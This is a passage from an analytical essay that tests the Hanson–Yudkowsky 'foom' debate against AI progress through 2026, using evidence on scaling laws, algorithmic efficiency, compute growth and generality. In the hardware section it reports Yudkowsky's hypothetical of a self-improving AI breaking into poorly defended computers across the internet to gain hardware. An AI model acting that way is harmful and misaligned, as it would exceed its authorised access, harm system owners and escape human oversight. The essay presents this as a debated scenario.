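L is the error and C is the compute. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. Researchers estimate a and b by training small models. The formula let companies roughly forecast the results of an expensive training run before paying for it. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI used such laws to recommend how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text, but they put too much into size. DeepMind's researchers corrected this in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion.

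Reasoning training became prominent in 2024. Developers had models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and rewarded reasoning that led to answers a computer could confirm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this helped about as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used for the main phase of training, though each answer takes much more compute to produce.

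Developers also make many small changes alongside these large ones. They rescale the numbers inside a network so that they don't become too large or too small, find better ways to encode word order, and rearrange calculations so that a chip spends less time moving data. They also filter their training text and test which mixture works best. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, and 1a3orn took this as typical of current progress and as a point for Hanson.

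### How much the largest innovations contributed

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure the compute-equivalent gain from each change. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain error and a new method needs 20, the gain is fivefold.

The researchers started with a small transformer, swapped its modern components for older ones one at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Most swaps increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate figures for all the changes since the LSTM gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the researchers measured only a 7.9-fold improvement when they tested the changes together.

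Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters, to find out whether the transformer's advantage grew with scale. At an easy error target the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, and at a harder one 29 times. A transformer stripped of four later refinements, by contrast, improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one. In terms of the formula above, the refinements lowered a, while the transformer raised b. When two methods differ in b, the gain from switching is not a fixed number but grows with the budget:

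gain = constant × C^(1 − b_old ÷ b_new)

Extending these curves to the training budgets of 2023 gave the following breakdown.

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division between size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Smaller changes that the study counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

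The shares are shares of doublings, because the gains multiply. A 352-fold gain is about 8.5 doublings out of a total of 11.7.

On this measure progress was extremely lumpy, but the figure for the transformer depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objected to an earlier version of the study, which estimated gains at 10^23 calculations from LSTM runs below 10^17. The revised version stops at about 10^22, which is still about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs. Few people have tried hard to make LSTMs scale well, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain when they varied their estimate of the difference in b by a quarter.

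The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with one extra refinement appears to become about 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries was therefore a single discovery, the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with computing budgets.

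*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their budgets were growing and they were looking for such methods. If so, the transformer's share partly reflects what people searched for, which makes it weaker evidence that intelligence has a simple core.

Progress since the transformer looks much more like Hanson's picture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, better recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient and better text made it 12 times as efficient, or about 1.24-fold and 1.51-fold a year. The text improved through wider collection and better extraction and filtering, which is the kind of accumulated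 detail Hanson had in mind. However, Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text as well.

Epoch AI's author also thinks that both explanations are needed, and has a best guess that better software cuts the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year. At that rate, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek would be a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their algorithms do not look very different. Better data and the growing value of the transformer at larger scales could explain much of that gain, but the author is not sure that their effects are large enough.

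### Ideas, work and measured gain

Perhaps half a dozen large ideas emerged between 2008 and 2026, including the transformer, the scaling laws and reasoning training. That makes Yudkowsky's "about ten" look reasonable, but he was counting insights into the nature of intelligence, as deep as Pearl's account of causality, and these were mostly discoveries that something worked. The transformer's inventors could not have known how large its advantage would become, because most of it appears only at scales nobody had yet tried. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the next such discovery may be just as hard to recognise in a small experiment.

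The small improvements look more important if progress is measured in engineering work. According to Patel and Han, much model research has gone into removing obstacles to larger training runs. As models grow, calculations become unstable, memory runs out and training becomes very slow. A fix for any of these problems may add nothing to efficiency on a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues' method measures little or no gain from it, yet a large model cannot be trained without it. Counting only measured gains therefore understates the importance of small improvements.

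Measured gain still matters because it bears most directly on how far ahead one project could get. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold for the largest compute budgets of 2017. The compute budgets of notable models were growing about 4.1-fold a year, so the advantage equaled roughly three years of that growth. Google published the transformer, but a company that had understood its value in 2017 and kept it secret might have had a formidable lead until somebody rediscovered it.

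Small insights can also produce a sudden jump if they are useless until the last one is in place. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky compared this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine-tenths of the digits right does not reach the person at all (p. 463). Hanson accepted that brain emulation might have such a threshold, since an almost correct emulation does not work. Language models have shown no such threshold overall in ordinary training. Their prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, and imperfect models have been useful enough to sell, although a particular skill may still appear abruptly.

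When Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, as evidence of lumpiness, Hanson replied in the 2018 post that one large advance should not much change anyone's estimate of how the sizes of advances are distributed, just as one big earthquake should not much change estimates for earthquakes. He said that two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed using citations as a test. The most-cited papers in any field take about the same share of its citations, and he predicted that recent machine learning would fit this pattern.

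The citation test is weaker than it looks, because a measure that hardly varies between fields may be unable to detect lumpiness at all. Citations follow the same curve in almost every field, yet Hanson accepts that particular big innovations brought much of the value in the case of nuclear weapons, and says that mathematicians like to see their field as built on a few powerful results. He noted that researchers might cite a paper according to its rank within its field rather than the size of its contribution, which would hide such differences, but he thought that unlikely.

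His request for two large advances in a row is a better test, and the result is close. The transformer was a very large advance. The Chinchilla correction was worth only about a hundredth as much by 2023, and the estimated tenfold gain from reasoning training lies between them. A power law with a few very large advances could produce that sequence. But Hanson drew one poor conclusion from his view. In the 2019 interview he argued that AI was unlikely to arrive by surprise because progress was not lumpy, and he put human-level AI at least a century away. Progress can be smooth and still very fast, and by 2026 a century looks far too long.

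Opinions differ on how many big insights remain. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026. If he is right, there are still big insights to find, but this doesn't show that any one laboratory will find them first.

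The verdict on lumpiness is split. Suppose Hanson's view gave a probability of 0.2, and Yudkowsky's 0.5, to one innovation bringing most of the measured gain. Suppose Hanson's also gave 0.9, and Yudkowsky's 0.5, to useful systems still needing an enormous number of small improvements. Both things happened. If the two outcomes are roughly independent, the odds move towards Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.4, which is about half a bit of evidence and well within the error of such guesses. Yudkowsky was right that a change of architecture could matter more than everything else together, but Hanson was right that turning an idea into a working system takes many small improvements, which counts against a small team in a basement being able to do it.

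### One general mind or many tools

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the kind of machine this work would produce. In a passage that 1a3orn quotes, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI with roughly human ability in a field such as biology research without building a whole mind that could learn many other jobs. He compared an AI with human skill in only one field to an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He made an exception for programs such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat people in a specialised, inhuman way.

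Hanson expected something closer to a growing toolbox. At Jane Street he said that a human head contains millions of algorithms, and that computers were slowly acquiring more of them (p. 453). In 2019 he told AI Impacts that the key to intelligence was having many tools, none of them fully general. He argued that most of the value in a company, school or trade lies in its specific tools, and he saw no reason for minds to be different. People who expect intelligence to have a simple essence may be drawing too much on mathematics and not enough on industry.

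The leading language models are much more general than that. One model can write a program, translate a letter, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Developers do not build a separate network for each occupation. Even a model sold mainly for programming has to understand requests in ordinary language and often something about the business the program is for.

Hanson could reply that the tools are inside the trained network, which may well contain a vast number of narrow procedures that nobody designed and few people can identify. He made a similar point about language in 2011, when he sided with the AI researcher Peter Norvig against the linguist Noam Chomsky and said that getting language right took a lot of messy detail and "no key architecture" (p. 475). Language models support him on the messy detail, since their skill with language lies in billions of parameters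 that nobody has reduced to a neat theory, but not on the architecture, since a single, fairly simple one learned all of it, along with much else.

From one generation of models to the next, scores in different fields mostly rise together, as they should if a single general ability lay behind them. This is weaker evidence for such an ability than it seems, because developers add compute, text and practice in many fields at once, so the scores would rise together even if nothing learned in one field helped in another. A better test would change the training in some fields and measure the effect on scores in the others.

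Patel and Han's experiment included something close to this. One of their text collections, the Pile, combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, court opinions and patents. Models trained on it did worse on easy English multiple-choice questions than models trained on a much smaller set of web pages recommended by Reddit users. Patel and Han suggest that the specialised material may have helped very little with the ordinary questions. Their models were tiny by current standards, the Pile's score was partly extrapolated, and larger models may carry over more of what they learn.

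The way developers train models also suggests that transfer has limits. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this would make no sense if models were close to learning the way people do. A new employee does not need a custom-built course for every piece of software. This kind of training is much closer to Hanson's slow collection of skills, except that the skills all end up in the same system.

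Specialised systems have also had great successes. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky imagined a general AI that absorbed knowledge from the internet, solved the problem of how a chain of amino acids folds into a protein's shape, and ordered custom proteins by email as a first step towards nanotechnology (p. 454). In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised network that could not hold a conversation or plan an experiment, largely solved the prediction of single protein structures. A narrow tool had done something he had pictured as the work of a general intelligence, though he gave the scenario as an illustration and did not predict that only a general mind could do this. AlphaFold also fits his exception for Deep Blue, because it does one step of biology very well and people still have to do the rest of the research.

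### The dispute over GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was a single large transformer trained to predict text, and it could attempt many tasks after seeing only a few examples. In a later exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". He remembered Hanson expecting developers to train separate systems for many fields, with little carrying over between them. He recalled answering that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet can still design cars. GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than Yudkowsky had expected, so he concluded that reality lay "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis".

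1a3orn searched the ebook for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find this argument. The closest passage, the one about toasters, contains a prediction that a human-level AI will have broad abilities, but not that its architecture will be simple. Yudkowsky's belief that only a few insights remained does not imply a simple design either. 1a3orn noted that a few principles are enough to explain how to steer a rocket, but rockets are complicated. He or she concluded that Yudkowsky mostly had not made the prediction unambiguously, but granted that the general tone of his writing was closer to it than Hanson's.

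That is fair, though the ebook contains somewhat more support for Yudkowsky than the search found. In 2011 he remarked that the human brain has 52 major areas on each side of its cortex and "just doesn't really look all that complicated" (page 444). Someone who thought this about the most general mind in existence would be less surprised than Hanson to see one simple network learn many skills. But Yudkowsky was talking about brains, and he did not turn the remark into a forecast about AI.

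Yudkowsky also conceded more in his later claim than he may have intended. By his own account, he had argued that complex architectures should generalise across fields, so GPT-3 surprised him too, even if it would have surprised Hanson more. GPT-3 can still be evidence for his view over Hanson's, even though he didn't predict it. The comparison with AlphaGo also counts against his argument about complexity. AlphaGo combined a search procedure with separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions, so its design was probably more complicated than GPT-3's, but it could only play Go.

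The evidence on generality modestly favours Yudkowsky. As he expected, the most capable systems for a wide range of skilled work are general ones. Hanson's view better explains why developers still train so many skills into them one by one, and AlphaFold shows that a specialised system can solve important scientific problems. If the success of general systems was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Hanson's, someone who started at even odds would now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of 67 per cent. A general system also makes one part of his larger scenario easier to imagine, because a single improvement can raise its ability in many fields at once, but its generality does not prevent a rival from making the same improvement.

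## Better algorithms or more computing power

A better algorithm can spread to any computer able to run it, but more compute requires buying chips, housing them and powering them. How much AI depends on each affects who can build it. If the programs of 2008 lacked only the right algorithms, a few people with ordinary computers might build AI first, possibly without outsiders noticing. If AI also requires an enormous amount of compute, its builders need rich investors and years of construction, which rivals can see and copy.

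### A mind on a desktop

In the comments under Hanson's *Whither Manufacturing?* (2008), Yudkowsky estimated how much hardware a mind needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had forecast in 1988 the speed of 2008's supercomputers and said they would match a human brain. Yudkowsky thought Moravec got the speed about right but overestimated what a mind requires. He suspected that one could build a mind roughly as capable as a person's on an ordinary desktop from 2008, or maybe even 1996, and that a superintelligence could fit one onto something substantially smaller (pp. 256–257). He called this a very rough guess with "no real numbers behind it".

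Yudkowsky started from the slowness of neurons. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second at best, so a brain can take only about a hundred sequential steps a second, while a desktop processor in 2008 took about two billion. The brain compensates with billions of neurons working in parallel, but Yudkowsky suspected that most of them were looking up stored answers that the brain was too slow to work out afresh (p. 266). A better-designed mind on faster hardware could do without much of this lookup.

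He also noted that a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees together do not match one person's intelligence. He concluded that in human evolution, better software almost certainly mattered far more than the extra hardware (p. 264). In 2013 he applied the idea to AI and expected better algorithms to bring most of the gains in an intelligence explosion (p. 627). He admitted on the next page that a large agency might run its AI on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning, and said he found this case hard to analyse.

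Hanson took nearly the opposite view in a July 2011 post called "Debating Yudkowsky". He wrote that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough for people to run old methods with more computing power, and that new architecture deserved only a little of the credit for recent successes (pp. 497–498). He expected the abilities of future superintelligences to come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources".

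Yudkowsky still gave hardware a part in his scenario (pp. 261–264). He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It might then break into poorly defended computers all over the internet, or find a service with almost unlimited demand and rent machines with the income. Ten thousand times as much computing power might only make it ten times as fast at improving itself, but every later improvement would also run on the added hardware, and so might lead to more improvements. He compared this to a pile of uranium, where adding more of the same metal can start a chain reaction. He wrote that human ancestors took about five million years to evolve brains five times as large, whereas an AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

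### The growth of training runs

The year after Hanson's post, a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest and started the current era of AI. Neural networks were decades old by then. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn argues that the most important thing about AlexNet was its code for graphics chips, rather than any particular algorithm. The code let its makers train a much larger network than before in about a week. This is almost exactly what Hanson meant by running old methods harder.

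The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly ten-thousandfold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), with a 90 per cent interval of four to six times a year. By mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers no longer publish these figures, so outsiders estimate them from the hardware. The LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* gives an estimate of about 1.3×10^27 operations for the models of 2026. This assumes about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 2×10^15 operations a second at low precision and kept 40 per cent busy for three months.

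Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this growth. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. Measured in doublings, roughly three-quarters of the increase came from spending more money. Hanson was right that old methods would succeed with more compute, but he attributed the extra compute to falling hardware costs.

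According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run on record cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Such figures cover the hardware and energy for one run, not salaries, experiments or failed attempts. In 2024, Epoch AI added up the full development costs of several important models and found that research staff accounted for between 29 and 49 per cent. It also calculated that the largest single runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if costs kept rising at the rate of the previous eight years.

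Companies also need compute to run experiments and serve customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the industry's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

Spending on this scale has ruled out most of the sudden gain in hardware that Yudkowsky imagined. An AI that already needs 200,000 chips can't suddenly acquire ten thousand times as many, because two billion chips at tens of thousands of dollars each would cost tens of trillions of dollars. His scenario still works if a capable AI can start on a few machines.

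### Dividing the credit

Researchers usually compare the two sources of progress by converting better software into an equivalent amount of hardware:

effective compute = compute used × gain in efficiency

Gundlach and colleagues used the same measure of gain, in which a threefold gain is worth as much as three times as many chips. "Software" here includes better training text as well as better algorithms, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* attributed more of the recent gain to better text than to better model designs.

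The best-known early estimate came from Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models and found that efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months. Compute had grown about ten-millionfold. On those figures, compute accounted for about three-fifths of the combined doublings and software for two-fifths.

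Later work has made the software figure less certain. Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, but some have better algorithms and data than others. If those laboratories also tend to train the largest models, it can be hard to separate the effect of better software from the effect of model size. The economist Parker Whitfill calculated that correcting for this might reduce the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine. Epoch AI's writer, who had made the same assumption in a paper, called the objection potentially devastating.

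*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much extra compute helps when the method stays about the same. It then attributes to software the improvement over time that compute can't explain. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of software progress range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Stated uncertainty |
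|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | possibly far too high |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023, growing budgets | 2.1-fold | depends on a long extrapolation |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4- to 5-fold | 1- to 10-fold (95 per cent) |
| Epoch AI, best guess including later training | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold (80 per cent) |

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that such figures probably count some gains twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60 per cent busy, then buys more, and the figure drops to 40 per cent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60. Insiders may call that a 1.5-fold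 improvement in software, but anyone who multiplies it by the full growth in chips will overstate the company's progress, since the engineers have only restored the efficiency lost in the expansion.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, divided the credit directly. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and looked for the causes of their different scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Their statistical model has this form, where y is a model's score as a fraction:

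ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + b × log(compute) + release period + developer + remainder

The release period captures improvements shared by the whole field, the developer term captures each company's private skill, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models. They estimate that compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the best model of the first year, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Shared improvements in software contributed only a factor of 7.5 over the period.

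The 5,000-fold figure looks too high. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on two trillion tokens, which took about 8×10^23 operations by the study's formula. A 5,000-fold increase would put GPT-4.5 at about 4×10^27, eight times as much as the largest run that Epoch AI knows of. Even if the true increase was 600-fold, the gain in compute would still be much larger than the shared gain in software.

More seriously, the equation gives compute the same value b throughout. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so the equation credits compute with some gains that depend on having a design that can use it. The choice of test matters too. GPT-4.5 came top on MMLU-Pro, but Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI itself had judged it worse at programming than a smaller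 model from Anthropic. On a test of difficult mathematics, Mertens and colleagues found that compute still accounted for about 73 per cent of the best model's performance at the end of the period.

Better algorithms have also done least for the kind of project Yudkowsky had in mind. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms brought perhaps a 20-fold gain over ten years for a training run of 10^16 operations, which a good desktop of 2008 could finish in a few days. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have brought a 32-fold gain in the same time. Developers already training on large clusters benefited far more from better algorithms.

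### What a 2008 desktop could do

For the desktop estimate, training a model and running it are separate questions. Yudkowsky's figure for a processor of the time was 2 GHz, or two billion clock cycles a second. A good desktop chip had four cores, and if each did about six arithmetic operations per cycle, the machine would do roughly 5×10^10 operations a second. Six per cycle is a rough assumption, and real programs would often run slower.

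Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the computer multiplies by every parameter and adds up the results. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.4×10^10 operations per token. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. Training also requires processing trillions of tokens.

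| Task | Operations | Time on the 2008 desktop |
|---|---|---|
| A training run of 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 63 million years |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4×10^22 | 53,000 years |
| Producing one token with that model | 1.4×10^10 | 0.3 seconds |

The desktop could thus produce three or four tokens a second, about as fast as a person speaks, if the model fitted in its memory. Seven billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at the usual precision and about 3.5 gigabytes after heavy compression, and a typical desktop in 2008 had two to four gigabytes of memory. With some extra memory, its owner could have held a conversation with a small language model, had one existed. A desktop in 1996 had a single processor of perhaps 200 megahertz and a few tens of megabytes of memory. It could not have held the model, and even with enough memory it would have needed about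 a minute per token.

No desktop of 2008 could have trained a language model like today's, so a small group with ordinary machines could not have used the methods that worked. Running one is far easier, which makes Yudkowsky's guess look less strange than it did before language models. But a 7-billion-parameter model falls well short of a capable person at most skilled work. Neither its speed on an old computer nor its long training time settles whether a mind of human ability could fit on such a machine.

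### Small models that catch up with large ones

The best evidence for Yudkowsky's side is how quickly small models overtake older, larger ones. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same compute to train. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers. A single company could produce two models whose efficiency differed more than 40-fold, so developers were not getting all they could from their hardware.

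The cost of matching GPT-2 has also fallen about 600-fold. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training it in 2019. Nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, now reaches the same level for $73, in three hours on eight H100 chips. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how that saving might break down: sixfold from cheaper hardware, eightfold from better text, fivefold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from fitting the program more closely to the chips. These are guesses he chose to fit the total. If each H100 did 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the 2008 desktop could do the same job in about 22 years. That is far too slow to be useful, but much less than 63 million years. The improvements all came within seven years.

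However, much of this progress in small models depends on large ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason that the cost of running a model of given quality keeps falling. The compute figure for a distilled model normally leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, so it understates what a developer starting from nothing would need. A small group can use distillation to follow the leaders at low cost, but not to overtake them.

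### A far more efficient design

Yudkowsky's defenders can also argue that the whole approach is wasteful. A person learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) says one definition of intelligence is how little data a mind needs to become competent in a field. He doubts that language models have improved much by that measure in recent years, and thinks developers have mainly given them broader and better data.

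In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes used the brain to estimate how much computing power and memory a mind needs. He multiplied the number of connections in the brain by how often signals cross them, which gave between 10^13 and 10^14 signals a second. Allowing one arithmetic operation per signal, he concluded that 10^14 operations a second would be more than enough for human-level thought at human speed. He expected the actual requirement to be a good deal lower, because a programmer who understood the brain's method could implement it directly instead of imitating each neuron. He also estimated that a brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes. He gave a 75 per cent chance that a single high-end gaming computer of 2023 would be enough.

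Even Byrnes's sympathetic estimate is about 2,000 times the assumed speed of the 2008 desktop, but it is an upper limit, so it neither confirms nor refutes Yudkowsky's guess. Forecasters on Metaculus were much less optimistic. Their median estimate of the computing power an AI would need to match human performance, five years after the first demonstration, was 3×10^17 operations a second, about 3,000 times Byrnes's limit.

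The brain is even more impressive as a learner. A person grows up in about twenty years, so learning everything an adult knows takes no more compute than running a brain for that long. Extrapolating from current methods, Byrnes calculates that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower for brains than for language models. He says he has no great explanation for the gap. Evolution may have given brains a head start, but he doubts that it built in much that a small team of programmers couldn't find by trial and error.

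Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that language models lack a fairly simple core of intelligence, and that developers make up for this with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. His evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The same kind of brain that evolved on the savannah later invented farming, science and rockets. Once researchers understand how the cortex learns, Byrnes expects they will be able to train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one gaming graphics chip, using a thousandth of the compute that went into training language models in 2022.

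Byrnes argues that a better algorithm could still be undiscovered even though people have spent billions of dollars looking for one. He concedes that valuable technologies rarely go undiscovered for long before a sudden breakthrough, but says that wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin could both have come years earlier than they did. He also points out that cause and effect confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. Byrnes expects people to find the next design, with language models serving as ordinary research aids comparable to programming tools. If language models do more of the searching than he expects, companies with enough chips to run many of them will have an advantage, which would weaken the case that an outsider with one gaming computer could find the design.

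This claim favours Hanson as a forecast of how people would build AI. The leading systems come from developers who use some of the largest computers in the world, and their training method, which needs those computers, has outperformed everything small groups have tried on ordinary machines. Suppose this outcome had a probability of 0.7 on Hanson's view and 0.3 on Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky thought it possible but did not expect it. The odds in Hanson's favour then rise by a factor of about 2.3, so someone who started at even odds would move to 70 per cent. Yudkowsky has already received credit for the importance of the transformer, and crediting him again here would count the same evidence twice. Hanson's forecast was only a few sentences long, and he did not predict in it how large the spending would become.

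Yudkowsky's claim that a desktop could run a human-level mind remains undecided. It requires only that a suitable program exists, and eighteen years without finding one is weak evidence that none does. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes a later conversation with Richard Ngo in which Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AI to run on a home computer from 1995, but that coming close might take a hundred years or a thousand. Nothing that happened by 2026 could have disproved a claim with that timescale, so it earns him little credit as a forecast. It also would have been a poor guide in 2008 to how much money and hardware the first powerful AI systems would need.

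## How much AI depends on accumulated human knowledge

Hanson expected future superintelligences to need vast "mental content", meaning facts, skills and habits, as well as computing power. He thought people owed most of their power to content that earlier generations had gathered very slowly. Yudkowsky thought a mind with the right design could rediscover most of this content itself, or absorb it so quickly that the centuries spent gathering it would hardly matter.

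How much AI depends on accumulated human knowledge affects how far a small project could get alone. If a machine needs most of what civilisation knows, it starts far behind the rest of the world, which already has that knowledge and keeps adding to it. But if it can close that gap in a few weeks, it doesn't need a large economy around it.

### A city in the desert

At Jane Street in 2011, Hanson compared a mind to a city (page 446 of the Hanson and Yudkowsky ebook). He said that New York has roads and subways in the wrong places, and that an architect could easily plan a better city and build it in a desert. He predicted that few people would move there, because a city is valuable mainly for the people already in it and the many specific things they do. He also thought that if a group of people were given better brains and left in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them,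 because it has everything people have built up since they acquired language (p. 449).

Yudkowsky again compared people with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have some skills that people lack, such as fishing ants out of an anthill with a branch, but they don't outperform people in any science by knowing more about it (p. 448). Yudkowsky thought people overtook species that had been adapting for millions of years longer because of the design of the human brain, while Hanson credited language, which let people pass on what they learned. Yudkowsky mentioned Kanzi, an ape who picked up human signs as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi did not become a scientist even though he grew up surrounded by human culture.

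The two examples are compatible. Chimpanzees show that content is useless to a mind that can't take it in, and the people in the forest show that a good mind without content is weak at first. The case for foom depends on how long that weakness lasts. Yudkowsky wrote that a mind running a million times faster than a brain would live through a year every 31 seconds, and through all the time since Socrates in about eight hours (p. 451). (The second figure should be about 21 hours, which hardly affects his argument.) He also argued that Hanson had to show that there was no "master trick" for producing content, not just that minds need it. Science looked to Yudkowsky like such a trick, since chemists and biologists rely on the same experimental method (p. 482). Hanson replied a few days later that science had needed a large enough community of people in contact with one another, and that earlier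 attempts had probably failed because they involved too few people (p. 496).

However, Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to rediscover everything. He said it would not need to go through college, because "you can just download it from the Internet" (p. 478). He therefore described two ways an AI could avoid accumulating knowledge slowly, by rebuilding it or by absorbing it from people. An AI that learns by reading most of what people have written is evidence against the first but fits the second quite well.

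### Cyc and knowledge entered by hand

Hanson and Yudkowsky's clearest disagreement about content concerned Cyc, a database of common-sense facts. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb until it could find no more useful changes. Lenat concluded that Eurisko had stalled because it contained too little knowledge. From 1984 his team typed facts into Cyc by hand, in a formal language. For example, they recorded that Bob works as an engineer by linking a symbol for Bob to a symbol for engineers with a third symbol for the relation. Another program drew conclusions from chains of such facts. Lenat planned to continue until Cyc contained enough knowledge to ask questions, read and learn for itself.

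In his 1 December 2008 post "I Heart Cyc", Hanson wrote that the Cyc database had "a truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" (p. 227). He thought Lenat's diagnosis was reasonable. If knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's facts, even if they had to translate them into another form. But Cyc had only a small fraction of common sense, and he saw "little cause for optimism" about human-level AI anytime soon. Still, if Lenat was right that designers overrated architecture, a foom that depended on architecture became less plausible.

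Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no knowledge, except perhaps some simple mathematics (pp. 228–229). He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string to test what the program could still do. IBM's Deep Blue would play chess exactly as well as before. Cyc's statement that Paris is the capital of France would become three random strings, and nothing else in the machine would connect the first one with a city. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of the moon. Hanson answered that replacing every word a person hears or says with a random one would also destroy that person's ability to converse, so he considered the test a terrible way to detect knowledge.

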